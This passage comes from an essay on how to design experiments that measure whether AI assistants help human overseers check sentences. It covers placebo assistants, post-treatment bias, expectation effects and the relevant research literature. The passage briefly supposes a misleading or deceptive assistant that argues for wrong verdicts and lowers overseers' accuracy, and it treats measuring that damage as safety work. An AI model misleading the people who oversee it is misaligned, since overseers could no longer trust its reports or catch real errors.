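But people who talked about the weaknesses of their theory also spent eight minutes thinking about it, and the control group did not. The comparison rules out the mere act of chatting as the explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of the AI's evidence from the effect of going over the matter again. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, used the same kind of control in an experiment with more than 4,000 Americans, some of whom discussed policy with an AI while the control group discussed travel. They note that they can't tell from their results which features of the policy conversations changed people's opinions. In an experiment on oversight, an unrelated conversation would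 also take overseers away from the sentence they are supposed to be checking.

A placebo assistant keeps overseers engaged with the task. Software developers can often make one by keeping the program and replacing the part they want to test, although making it convincing takes care. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of InsightApp for Anxiety, Valued Action, and Psychological Resilience* describes a trial of a self-help app in which the control group used the same app with attention and memory exercises in place of its coaching. It is worth measuring whether users expect as much from the substitute, because expectations can matter even when there is no working software behind them. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) tested this possibility with a sham adaptive system.

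### Bad advice as a baseline

An assistant that gives bad advice is easier to build than one that gives none, so experimenters may be tempted to use it as the baseline. The difference from the good assistant then has two parts:

good − bad = (good − placebo) + (placebo − bad)

Suppose an assistant that argues for the wrong verdict lowers overseers' accuracy to 54%. The difference between good and misleading advice is then 16 points, of which 4 are the value of good advice and 12 are the damage done by misleading advice. Reporting all 16 points as the benefit of good advice would overstate that benefit fourfold, and the figure would even exceed the total effect of 10 points.

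Using a mildly degraded assistant as the comparison causes the opposite error. Suppose the good assistant is right on 85 sentences out of 100 and the degraded one on 80. Overseers might then score 70% with the good assistant and 69% with the degraded one. The difference is only 1 point because the degraded assistant still provides 3 of the 4 points that the content of the advice adds. A reader who mistook the degraded assistant for a placebo would conclude that the advice hardly matters.

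A bad assistant can give both useful and misleading advice, so its score may fall anywhere, including by coincidence at the placebo's 66%. The noisy forecasting assistant probably gave both. A manipulation check on the advice participants actually received would help show how a degraded assistant compares with a placebo, and a placebo group would show this directly.

In a true-or-false task, an assistant that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, once overseers notice the pattern. If overseers learn the correct answer after each sentence, some will start choosing the opposite of what the misleading assistant recommends, and their scores will rise.

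Bad advice is still worth testing for its own sake. The 12-point gap between the placebo and misleading-advice groups measures how much a faulty or deceptive assistant could lower overseers' performance, which is important for safety.

### Why adjusting for time or messages does not help

Some experimenters may hope to do without a placebo group. They could record how long each overseer spent and how many messages each one sent, then compare assisted and unassisted people who spent equally long. They would reason that any remaining gap must be due to content.

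In a hypothetical experiment, 100 overseers work with an assistant and 100 work without one. Each group contains 50 careful people, who always get 70% right, and 50 hasty people, who always get 50% right. Neither the assistant nor time spent affects anyone's accuracy, so both groups average 60%. People with the assistant take longer because they have more to read.

| | Took long | Average score | Were quick | Average score |
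|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 25 careful | 70% | 25 careful, 50 hasty | 57% |
| Assistant | 50 careful, 25 hasty | 63% | 25 hasty | 50% |

People with the assistant score 7 points lower than those without it, both among those who took a long time and among those who were quick. An analyst who adjusted for time would therefore report that the assistant lowers overseers' accuracy by 7 points, even though it didn't lower it at all. Random assignment had made the two groups alike, but sorting them by time undid this. Taking a long time without an assistant is a sign of a careful person, whereas people with one may take a long time only because they have a lot to read.

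Statisticians call this post-treatment bias because it comes from adjusting for something the treatment has already affected. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that the bias can have any direction or size, and that a larger sample doesn't remove it. They demonstrate this with an experiment in which 1,234 people read a short biography of an American state judge. Some were also told that Donald Trump had named her as a possible choice for the Supreme Court. Most participants were Democrats, and the added information lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 on a four-point scale.

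Montgomery and colleagues then adjusted for how far apart participants placed their own politics and the judge's. The effect shrank to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. The line about Trump appeared to raise support by 0.26 among participants who placed themselves close to her and to lower it by 0.46 among the rest. This happened because the line had made participants see her as more conservative, so those who felt close to her after reading it were themselves more conservative than those who felt close to her without reading it.

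Montgomery and colleagues found this mistake in 35 of the 75 experimental studies that three leading political science journals published from 2012 to 2014. Dropping participants for what they did after assignment is one form of it, and Schoenegger and colleagues did this with people who hadn't engaged with their chatbot. Excluding equal numbers from each group can still bias the comparison, because the people excluded may differ between groups.

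In oversight experiments, the assistant's design clearly affects engagement, which makes engagement a poor variable to adjust for, even though it is tempting because it is so easy to log. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people engaged significantly more when the interface asked for their own input or asked them questions than when they decided alone. Adjusting for message counts has an additional problem, because overseers with no assistant send no messages and so can't be compared with someone who sent five. Adjusting for time also fails when comparing the good-advice and placebo groups, because it removes the part of the content's effect that came from making people think longer, and it unbalances the groups.

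Experimenters can safely adjust for anything they measured before assignment, such as each overseer's speed and accuracy on practice items, and this makes the estimates more precise. They should report the time overseers spend and the messages they send after assignment as outcomes. If the placebo group spent half as long as the good-assistant group, for example, that would suggest that the content effect includes a lot of extra thinking.

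### What psychotherapy trials reveal about placebos

Psychotherapists have long faced the problem of removing one ingredient from a conversation while keeping the rest, and their results depend heavily on the comparison group. Sioziou, Stefanou and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive behavioural therapy compared to control conditions in treating bulimia nervosa*, combined 42 trials of the therapy for bulimia and binge eating. Patients who had the therapy were 3.2 times as likely to recover as patients on a waiting list, but only 1.5 times as likely as patients who used self-help. The therapy reduced binge frequency by 0.88 standard deviations compared with waiting. Compared with self-help, the reduction was 0.14, which could be due to chance.

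Neither figure isolates what the therapist's techniques contribute. Waiting lists appear to exaggerate the benefit of therapy, and Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024) note in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* that the exact causes are still unclear. Self-help materials may contain much of the same advice as the therapy, which would make them more like a mildly degraded assistant than a placebo. A psychological placebo would fall between waiting lists and self-help, but Sioziou and colleagues list none among the 42 trials, which used waiting lists 30 times and self-help 10 times.

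Locher, Gaab and Blease (2018), in *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo*, explain why a proper placebo for psychotherapy is difficult to make. It would have to copy everything about the therapy except the technique under test, including an empathetic therapist, a believable account of why the treatment works and encouragement about the outcome. The therapist would also have to be unaware that the treatment was a placebo, which is hardly possible when the treatment consists of what the therapist says.

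Mohr and colleagues observe that researchers often define the control therapy by what its therapists must not do, such as discuss a patient's beliefs, and assume that the therapists will provide warmth and attention without being told to. The forecasting experiment's control assistant, which was told not to forecast, was poorly specified in much the same way. *Breathing control training as a treatment for functional seizures (BREATHS trial)* plans to use Befriending, one of the better-specified alternatives, as its control. The same clinicians meet patients as often and for as long as in the real treatment, and follow a written manual for having friendly conversations without giving direction.

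Another approach, which psychotherapists call dismantling, is to compare a full course of therapy with a version that lacks one component. Locher and colleagues report that reviews of these trials have found little evidence that full versions work better than partial ones. The missing components may do nothing, but Mohr and colleagues warn that such trials are often too small to detect a difference, and the rest of the therapy may compensate for what was removed.

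One of the trials that Locher and colleagues discuss looks much like the comparison between good and bad forecasting assistants. Kim and colleagues taught one group of patients with panic disorder to breathe in a way that raised the carbon dioxide in their breath and another group to lower it. Neither group did better than the other, and the researchers credited the features that the two treatments shared. That may be right, but both treatments, like both forecasting assistants, could still have contained useful content, because either kind of training could have taught patients that they can control their breathing.

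Another argument is that the idea of a placebo makes no sense when the treatment is talk. In medicine, a placebo effect is any effect of a treatment that doesn't come from its physical properties. Kirsch, Wampold and Kelley reason that psychotherapy works entirely by non-physical means, so all its effects would be placebo effects under this definition. Blease (2018), in *Psychotherapy and Placebos*, replies that their definition is a loose, everyday one that experts shouldn't accept.

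This difficulty does not arise with overseers' assistants, because their active ingredient can be defined fairly exactly. Advice is empty if it gives no clue to the right verdict beyond what is already in the item, and researchers can check this because they know the right verdicts. Blinding is also easier, since software can deliver both versions without any staff member knowing who has which. It is still hard to make an empty assistant that people keep reading.

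### Whether it matters where the gain comes from

When the only choice is between this assistant and no assistant, the total effect is the right measure, and the study doesn't need a placebo. If overseers catch 10 points more of the errors with the panel open, fewer errors get through, whether the quotation or the pause caused the improvement.

Trial designers distinguish explanatory trials, which test whether a treatment works, from pragmatic trials, which test whether doctors should use it. Muthumaraswamy, Baggott and colleagues (2025), in *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention*, describe Schwartz and Lellouch's example of a drug that patients take for 30 days to make their radiotherapy more effective. In an explanatory trial, the control group should also wait 30 days before radiotherapy, so that only the drug differs. The control group in a pragmatic trial should get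 radiotherapy at once, as patients would in practice.

A company deciding whether to deploy an assistant wants a pragmatic trial, which should compare the assistant with whatever the overseers would otherwise do. They would usually do something, and the obvious cheap option is to take a second look. If overseers reach 64% with a second look and 70% with the assistant, the assistant's 6-point advantage has to justify its cost and the risk that overseers will start to defer to it. If the assistant also doubles the time per sentence, the fair comparison may be with two unaided overseers checking each sentence.

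A developer that can pay for either a better model or a better interface needs to know how much of the gain came from the advice's content and how much from engagement. Suppose next year's model gives advice worth twice as much to overseers. Because only 4 of the 10 points came from the advice, doubling its value would raise the score from 70% to 74%. A developer that credited the advice with all 10 points would expect 80%. If the developer already has the upgrade, the old version makes a good comparison group. The gap between the versions measures what the upgrade adds, though it would badly understate the value of the advice as a whole.

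Sometimes designers want an assistant to produce engagement. Mohr and colleagues advise against controlling for general factors like this when they are an integral part of the treatment and the aim is to test whether it works. This advice applies to an assistant that only asks overseers questions to make them think. Comparing it with a placebo that made them think just as much would cancel the effect the designers want to measure, so a second look or written reflection would be a better comparison.

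To make claims about advice quality, an experimenter needs at least three groups: one that gets no help, one that gets a placebo and one that gets the good assistant. The most useful fourth is a second-look group, because it shows how much of the engagement effect the developer could have achieved without building an assistant.

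## Controlling for what people expect of an AI

A placebo assistant isolates the effect of the advice's content only if people expect as much from it as from the real one. How much this matters depends on how much belief alone can change accuracy. Researchers have tested the effect of belief by telling people that an AI was helping them when there was no AI.

### Experiments with an AI that did nothing

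Kosch, Welsch and colleagues ran two such experiments for *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*. Participants had 45 seconds to rearrange each set of jumbled letters into an English word. The first experiment recruited 369 people. The researchers told one group that the puzzles would not adapt to them. They told a second group that the software would pick easier or harder puzzles based on their errors, and a third that an AI would do so by reading their heart rate and emotions through the webcam. In fact, everyone got the same 20 puzzles in random order.

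In the second experiment, 100 new participants solved 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. The researchers analysed data from 255 people in the first experiment and 75 in the second. Most of those they excluded had misunderstood the instructions.

Participants forecast their performance on a seven-point scale, then rated it on the same scale afterwards. The table compares each sham with no help. It gives the effect size r for the ratings, where 0.1 is usually considered small and 0.3 medium. The last column gives the change in the percentage of puzzles solved, with a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published results.

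| Supposed help | Expected performance | Self-rated performance | Actual performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-based, first experiment | 0.24 | 0.17 | +0.5 points (−4 to +5) |
| Webcam AI, first experiment | 0.14 (may be chance) | 0.03 (may be chance) | −3.0 points (−8 to +2) |
| Webcam AI, second experiment | 0.64 | 0.45 | +0.4 points (−5 to +6) |

In the second experiment, people expected to solve 24.4 puzzles out of 40 with the AI and 21.1 without it. They solved about 24 either way, but afterwards they still rated their performance with the AI more highly.

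Kosch and colleagues calculate that the second experiment's results are 7.7 times as likely if the sham had no effect on accuracy as if it had one. But the calculation gives large effects a lot of weight, so it does little to rule out small ones. They had planned to detect a difference of 2.8 points, assuming that the gap between a person's two scores would have a standard deviation of 10 points. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 25, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more. An assistant's whole benefit to overseers may be smaller than that.

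The researchers do see one sign of an effect on accuracy, since people who expected more also solved more. In the first experiment the correlation was 0.40 in the webcam group and 0.12 in the group without help. People who are good at word puzzles probably expect to do well at them, which could explain a correlation without any placebo effect. In that case the two groups should have similar correlations, and the difference between 0.40 and 0.12 may be chance (p ≈ 0.06). In the second experiment, people who expected a bigger boost from the AI tended to get one (a correlation of 0.28). Comparing people with themselves removes fixed differences in skill, but not the effect of warming up. Participants made a forecast before each round, so someone who had warmed up by the second round might both expect more and solve more.

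Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tried to lower expectations as well as raise them. They tested 66 people in a laboratory and kept the data from 64. In each of 400 trials, a letter flashed for a twentieth of a second, and participants pressed a key to say which of two letters it had been. In half of the trials, an AI supposedly read their stress levels from electrodes on their fingers and adjusted the pace to match. The researchers told 31 people that the system had improved earlier users' performance. They told the other 33 that it was unreliable and had made users perform worse and feel more stressed.

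Both groups thought they did better with the AI on. Averaged over forecasts and later self-ratings, they gave themselves 142 correct answers out of 200 with it and 130 without it. The difference was 12 or 13 answers (interval about 6 to 19), or 0.53 standard deviations. Ratings were about half a point lower on a seven-point scale with the negative description, but the interval ran from a full-point drop to just above zero, so the data neither clearly show an effect nor exclude one.

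An online follow-up suggests that some people hadn't absorbed the description. All 90 participants in the analysis read the negative version and took a quiz on it. The 44 who could continue regardless of their answers expected to get 20 more answers right with the AI than without it. The 46 who had to get every quiz question right to continue expected about 3 more, which may be due to chance, but they still expected to be faster with the AI.

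People in the laboratory were right 90.1% of the time with the supposed AI and 89.4% without it. They were also 7 milliseconds faster with it (0.12 standard deviations), whereas practice over the session made them 23 milliseconds faster. Kloft and colleagues interpret this as a placebo effect on behaviour, which earlier studies had not found, and attribute it to people gathering information more quickly.

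The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The speed analysis uses more than 22,000 key presses and gives each person a separate average speed, but it assumes that the AI label affects everyone equally. If each of the 58 people in that analysis counts as one observation, an effect of 0.12 gives a t-value of about 0.9, which could easily be due to chance. People who later said they hadn't believed in the AI also sped up just as much as those who had, which is odd if belief caused the speedup. Only 27 of the 64 participants had fully believed in it.

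These experiments are strong evidence against judging an assistant by how well overseers think they did with it. They provide little evidence that expectations raise accuracy, but people had little chance to try harder because the letter vanished at once and the puzzles had a time limit. An overseer who expects help can choose how long to spend on a sentence, so expectations could have more effect on accuracy there.

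### Giving both groups the same expectations

*The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* (Boot, Simons and colleagues, 2013) argues that an active control is not enough by itself, because keeping the control group busy doesn't make its members expect as much improvement as the treatment group. Experimenters can attribute a difference to the treatment only if both groups expected the same improvement.

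One example is research on whether action video games sharpen attention and perception. In these trials, some people trained on a fast shooting game such as Unreal Tournament, while others played Tetris or The Sims for the same amount of time. The action-game group improved more on certain tests. Boot and colleagues ran two surveys of 200 people each. Participants watched a short video of one of the games, then saw the tests and predicted whether playing the game would improve their scores. The University of Illinois' *Placebo effect largely ignored in psychological intervention studies* reports that people expected more improvement from the action game on the same tests where the trials had found larger gains.

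The trials can't distinguish gains caused by expectations from gains caused by the training. A shooting game obviously requires players to see things quickly, so people may have correctly predicted gains that the training itself produced.

The same kind of survey can also show that people don't expect more from a treatment than from its control. For *Is the Effect of Aerobic Exercise on Cognition a Placebo Effect?*, Stothart, Simons and colleagues (2014) asked some people how much a walking programme would improve performance on three mental tests, and asked others the same about stretching and toning, the usual control activity in exercise trials. Among the 171 people analysed, expectations did not differ significantly between the two activities and were slightly higher for stretching and toning. However, the researchers had excluded people who already knew of a link between aerobic exercise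 and mental performance, who might have expected the most from walking. A survey about AI assistants should include the equivalent people, because most overseers will have heard a great deal about AI.

Few trials of brain training have followed this advice. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* (Masurovsky, 2020) reviewed 19 trials in healthy older adults published between 2016 and 2018. Only 4 measured expectations, all after the training, and only 9 had an active control. Simons and others had already complained in a larger 2016 review that many studies lacked an active control. Goncalves and colleagues (2026) still list uncontrolled expectations among the problems critics find in this research.

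In Masurovsky's review, 9 of the 10 trials without an active control reported a benefit, as did 7 of the 9 trials with one. The difference is larger for the bolder claim that training improves broad abilities unlike the tasks people practised. Five of the 10 trials without an active control made that claim, compared with 1 of the 9 that had one, though these numbers are small. None of the six trials that made the claim had measured expectations.

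One trial in the review shows why it is worth asking participants what they expect. Souders and colleagues found that people who trained on a set of brain games improved more on a memory test than people who played puzzle games. Participants had expected the puzzles to help more, so their expectations can't explain the result.

### The balanced placebo design

Matching expectations removes them from a comparison but doesn't show how much they matter. To measure their effect, experimenters have to vary belief and content separately. Medical researchers do this with the balanced placebo design, which crosses what people hear about a treatment with what they get. *A novel provocation protocol to identify nocebo effects in clinical practice* (2026) describes its four groups. Two get the drug and two get a placebo. In each pair, the researchers tell one group it is getting the drug and the other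 it is getting the placebo.

In an oversight experiment, every overseer could see a panel of text under each sentence. For half of them, the panel would contain good advice, and for the other half, equally fluent text with no bearing on the verdict. The experimenters would tell half of each group that an AI had checked the sentence, and the rest that the text was filler for testing the layout. The running example could then give these accuracies:

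| What overseers hear | Good advice | Empty advice | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An AI has checked this sentence" | 70% | 66% | 4 points |
| "This text is filler" | 65% | 61% | 4 points |
| Effect of belief | 5 points | 5 points | |

Each row holds belief fixed and varies the content, while each column does the reverse. The two effects are additive here, since 61 + 4 + 5 = 70.

But suppose that people who think the text is filler skip most of it and score 62% with good advice instead of 65%. The content then adds 4 points for people who believe in the assistant and only 1 point for those who don't. Belief adds 8 points with good advice and 5 with empty advice. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* (2023) warns that when belief and treatment interact like this, subtracting the placebo group's result from the treated group's can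 overestimate or underestimate the drug's effect.

This kind of interaction is probably more common with advice than with drugs, because advice has no effect until someone reads it and takes it seriously, while a drug enters the bloodstream whatever the patient believes. Part of the 8 points would therefore come from the advice itself, which people read properly only when they trust it. A company whose overseers will know they have an AI assistant should use the top row.

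Good advice is also hard to pass off as filler. An overseer who reads that the Chrysler Building overtook the Eiffel Tower in 1930 will notice that this is relevant to the sentence. It is easier to keep the advice the same and change what people are told about who wrote it.

### The same AI under another name

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, used the same kind of conspiracy dialogue as Costello and colleagues had before, and told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Each of the 955 participants described a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that experts reject. OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued against it over two rounds.

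Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. The label made no significant difference, which suggests that the arguments caused the drop. A related experiment tested this more directly by removing the evidence from the dialogues.

Boissin and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of a model that leaves out both the label (AI or expert) and the AI's conversational style. That comparison drops six terms at once, so the evidence for dropping each one is much weaker, at about 9 to 1. The label was also only partly convincing. Among people told they were talking to an expert, 45% later wrote about a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The content was also not exactly the same under both labels, because the AI was replying to what people wrote, and those who knew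 it was an AI used a slightly narrower vocabulary.

A newer experiment had a different result. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 argue with people about COVID-19 conspiracy theories, using the same prompts whether it was labeled an AI or a human. Confidence in the theories fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by 13 among those who thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, a difference of 5.9 points (95% CI 2.6 to 9.2).

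The researchers had excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and they acknowledge that this may have left the most gullible. About 180 people remained under the human label. If the excluded 87 hadn't changed their minds, including them would cut the difference to less than 2 points. Ballot and colleagues suggest that the two studies may disagree because people are warier of an AI on matters of health, or because attitudes to AI have become more negative since the earlier study. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) also finds that reputation matters. People led to see a chatbot as biased rated it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive.

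So expectations of an AI can also work against it. If overseers distrust their assistant, a trial may understate the value of its advice. But these experiments measured how far people changed their views, while an overseer needs to reach the right verdict. Nobody seems to have run the label experiment on a task where researchers could mark the answers right or wrong.

### Measuring what overseers believed

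Experimenters should ask about expectations before and after use. They should ask the first question once people have tried their assistant on a few practice items, using the same units as the score: "Out of 100 sentences, how many do you expect to judge correctly?" Similarly, in the second trial of *Action video game play facilitates "learning to learn"*, a 2021 report on training with video games, people answered the questionnaire after an introduction to their game but before the training began.

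After the last item, everyone estimates how many they got right. This second answer reflects experience as well as expectation, so it can't replace the first. Belief is unlikely to explain a 4-point gap in accuracy if the good-assistant group expects 75 and the placebo group expects 74, but it might if the placebo group expects only 68.

When participants know that there is more than one version, the experimenters should also ask which they think they had, and how sure they are. Experimenters usually test whether people guess better than chance, but it is more useful to compare how many in each group think they had the real assistant. If 70 people out of 100 in each group think so, belief is balanced, even though most of the placebo group is wrong. An imbalance is harder to interpret, because people may recognise a good assistant by the help it gives them. Asking early on as well, before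 participants have had much chance to judge the help, makes it easier to tell whether the placebo was unconvincing from the start.

Researchers should report both sets of answers for every group and keep everyone in the main analysis, including people who realized they had been given a placebo. Where a placebo isn't possible, Kosch and colleagues suggest adjusting for expectations statistically. The adjustment should use only expectations that people report before they learn which version they are getting, to avoid post-treatment bias.

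Recruitment can also shape expectations. Masurovsky describes a study in which people who answered a flyer for "Brain Training & Cognitive Enhancement" scored higher on tests after training than people who answered a neutral one. An advertisement to recruit overseers should therefore not promise a powerful AI.

### How much deception ethics committees accept

In a balanced placebo design, researchers tell half of the participants something false. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (2005) calls the design the clearest example of the tension between studying placebo effects and the ethics of research on people. Ethics committees have nevertheless approved this kind of deception when the risk was small and participants learned the truth afterwards.

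Kosch and colleagues explained the sham at the end and let people withdraw their data, and Kloft and colleagues asked for consent a second time. Ballot and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed in advance to take part in deceptive studies, and told the chatbot to admit to being an AI if anyone asked. MIT's ethics committee classed Boissin and colleagues' experiment as minimal risk and exempt. A committee would have more reason to object if the overseers were making live decisions, because they could miss real errors when given empty advice. Researchers can avoid this risk by using test items with known answers.

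Researchers can deceive fewer people by testing each participant in more than one condition, which *Interaction between drug and placebo effects* (2010) recommends partly for ethical reasons. When the treatment is advice, participants need new items in each condition.

Experimenters could also avoid lying by varying the odds. Out of 1,000 overseers, they tell 500 that nine in ten of them will get the real assistant, and the other 500 that one in ten will. The first group then contains 450 people with good advice and 50 with empty advice, and the second has these numbers reversed, so belief and content still vary separately. However, two of the four combinations of belief and advice have only 50 people each, and odds of nine in ten probably raise expectations less than a flat assurance would.

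## Measuring the effect of extra thought and of lost effort

Besides changing what overseers expect, an assistant can make them think again about a sentence, which raises accuracy, or let them stop thinking about it sooner, which may lower accuracy. An experiment that measures only the combined effect could therefore find no engagement effect even when both are large.

### What a second answer is worth

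The simplest form of extra thought is answering the same question twice. In 2008, Vul and Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess at each. Some people gave the second guess immediately and others three weeks later. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment with Belgian students. The table gives the mean squared error in both experiments, so lower is better.

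| Experiment | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, second guess at once | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Original, three weeks later | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Replication, second guess at once | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Replication, three weeks later | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

In every row, the average of a person's two guesses beats either guess alone, although the second guess is worse than the first. Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the true figure is 32% and someone guesses 20% and then 50%, the guesses are 12 and 18 points off, but their average is only 3 points off. The benefit is small, though, with the typical error in the largest group (after taking square roots) falling from about 24 percentage points to 23. Two other attempts to repeat the experiment found gains less than half as large.

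These people would have lost accuracy if their second guess had replaced their first, as an overseer's final verdict does. Part of the reason may be that they were told to give a different number after already giving the one they thought best. They also had to answer from memory, whereas an overseer taking a second look can often search for evidence. Overseers could average their two judgments if they gave a probability each time instead of answering "accurate" or "inaccurate". Someone who is first 80% sure that a sentence is accurate and then 40% sure would end up at 60%.

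Perhaps people need a push to think differently the second time. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, argued that many judgements are biased because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, turned this idea into an instruction and tested it on 101 students in Basel, who estimated the dates of 40 historical events. About half then had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too early or too late, and estimate again. The rest estimated again without this instruction.

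Averaging the two estimates reduced the error by 4.1% for students who had considered the opposite and by 0.3% for the others. Averaging a student's first estimate with that of another randomly chosen student reduced the error by 7.1%.

The advantage of considering the opposite disappears under a different measure of accuracy. Herzog and Hertwig calculated the improvement on each question and took each student's median. But students who just answered again gave the same date 20% of the time, which counts as no improvement, and for 29 of those 51 students the median was zero. White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, compared each student's median error before and after averaging. Both groups improved by 5.1 years, from about 131 years to about 126. Another group, which Herzog and Hertwig added to check that different prize rules didn't explain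 their result, also improved by 5.1 years.

Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, accept that the advantage depends on the measure. They see nothing wrong with counting repeated answers, because people really are reluctant to change their minds and the instruction is meant to overcome that. This is a fair defence of their measure, but there is still little reason to expect that telling overseers to consider the opposite will leave fewer errors than telling them to look again.

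The gain from consulting oneself is also limited. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed about 1.2 million guesses from competitions run by a Dutch casino chain. Visitors guessed how many objects were in a large champagne glass, with €100,000 for the closest guess, and many guessed several times. Averaging five or even ten guesses from one person was less accurate than averaging one guess each from two people.

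The reason is that a person's error has a part that varies from guess to guess and a part that stays the same. Call the variance of the first part σ² and the variance of the second part, across people, τ². Someone who averages endless guesses removes all of σ² but keeps τ². Averaging one guess from each of T people leaves (σ² + τ²)/T. Setting the two equal gives

T = 1 + σ²/τ²

In the casino data, τ² was about twice σ², so the average of unlimited guesses from one person would be about as accurate as the average of single guesses from one and a half people. Waiting between guesses helped, probably because people partly forgot their earlier answer, but it did not change the overall result. Rereading may likewise remove an overseer's careless errors, but probably not the errors she makes consistently.

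### More doubt without better judgement

Reflection can also change what people believe without bringing them closer to the truth. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tested this on conspiracy theories with 2,036 Americans in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*. Participants rated their agreement with several statements from 0 to 10, and the researchers picked one statement that each person agreed with, with a rating as close to 8 as possible.

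One group then discussed their conspiracy theory with a chatbot, which asked about their reasons and their doubts but offered no facts of its own. A second group wrote down their doubts about the theory, and a third wrote down their reasons for believing it. A fourth group wrote down doubts about an ordinary claim about food, for example that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Everyone then rated their statement again.

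Agreement fell in all four groups, and no two groups differed significantly, so the chatbot showed no advantage over an empty text box. The smallest p-value for any pair was 0.074, which means a modest difference may exist. If it does, the people who wrote down their doubts probably changed most.

All four groups reflected, so no group simply rated its statement twice. This matters because the researchers chose statements that people had just rated highly, and some of those ratings would have been high by chance and fallen the second time anyway. Even people who listed reasons in favour of their theory believed it less afterwards. They may have noticed how weak their reasons were, or they may just have drifted back towards their usual rating. The drift may be small, since belief barely fell in Costello and colleagues' neutral-chat groups, although those researchers selected the beliefs differently.

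The drop was about as large for the food claims as for the conspiracy theories, whatever caused it. Meyer and colleagues warn that reflection could weaken true beliefs as well as false ones. If most of the claims people doubt are false, a general increase in doubt looks like an increase in accuracy.

The same could happen in an oversight experiment. Suppose unaided overseers accept 80% of accurate sentences and reject 40% of inaccurate ones. An assistant that only asks "Are you sure?" makes them more suspicious of everything, so they accept 60% of the accurate sentences and reject 60% of the inaccurate ones. On a test with 50 sentences of each kind, they get 60 right with or without the assistant. If 80 of the 100 sentences are inaccurate, the assistant raises their score from 48 to 60, even though they are no better at telling the two kinds apart. Experimenters can catch this by reporting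 scores separately for accurate and inaccurate sentences.

### Assistants that take sides

An assistant may provoke more thought if it disagrees with the user. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* (2025) describes randomised trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with the help of either a politically slanted or a neutral version of GPT-4o. People with a slanted assistant performed better, engaged more and showed less bias in their evaluations. The benefits were larger when the assistant's politics opposed their own. But people gave the slanted assistants too little credit and the neutral ones too much.

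The proposed explanation is that neutral assistants let people disengage, while partisan ones keep them thinking. This resembles the "induced deliberation" that Schoenegger and colleagues suggested for forecasters with a bad adviser. But an assistant with opposing views also presents arguments that the user may never have heard. A conservative who reads a progressive assistant's case against a headline is both provoked and given new information, and either could improve the evaluation. The larger benefit from opposing views is therefore consistent with both explanations.

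People may well engage more with an assistant because it gives them something new to think about, so the increase in engagement doesn't show whether the assistant's manner or its content is responsible. A slanted assistant that shares the user's politics is a more useful comparison. It probably adds fewer unfamiliar arguments, so if users still do better with it than with a neutral assistant, it becomes more plausible that provocation or some other effect of its manner explains the difference. But it may also cite facts that a neutral assistant leaves out, so its content could still contribute.

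Experimenters could separate the effect of the assistant's arguments from the effect of its stance by varying them independently. All participants would evaluate the same headline. Half would see the strongest opposing arguments and half would see none. In each half, the assistant would either say that it disagreed with the user or remain neutral. The assistant that disagrees but gives no arguments is the important case, because it challenges users without giving them new information. If it helped as much as an assistant that disagreed and gave arguments, the arguments would have contributed little.

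### Less effort with a better AI

Engagement has mostly meant more thought so far, but it can also mean less, because a person with a reliable assistant has less reason to work hard. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a model in which human effort falls as the AI improves, so a better AI can produce a worse joint result. To test it, he hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and judge the applicants' ability in mathematics. The data came from an international test of adult skills (Collins 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*).

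Recruiters with the lower-quality AI were less likely to automatically select the candidate it recommended, according to a summary by Harvard's D3 research institute. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) cites a nearly 40% fall in effort with more precise predictions, and a setting in which people were more accurate overall with less precise ones.

This creates a problem for any experiment that compares a good assistant with a degraded one, because people who notice that the degraded assistant is unreliable may work harder to make up for it. Suppose the good assistant's information is worth 8 points more than the degraded assistant's, but overseers who trust the good assistant check less and lose 5 points. The experiment would find a difference of only 3 points. This effect is less likely to explain the forecasting result, because the bad assistant in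 that experiment had instructions to sound like an expert.

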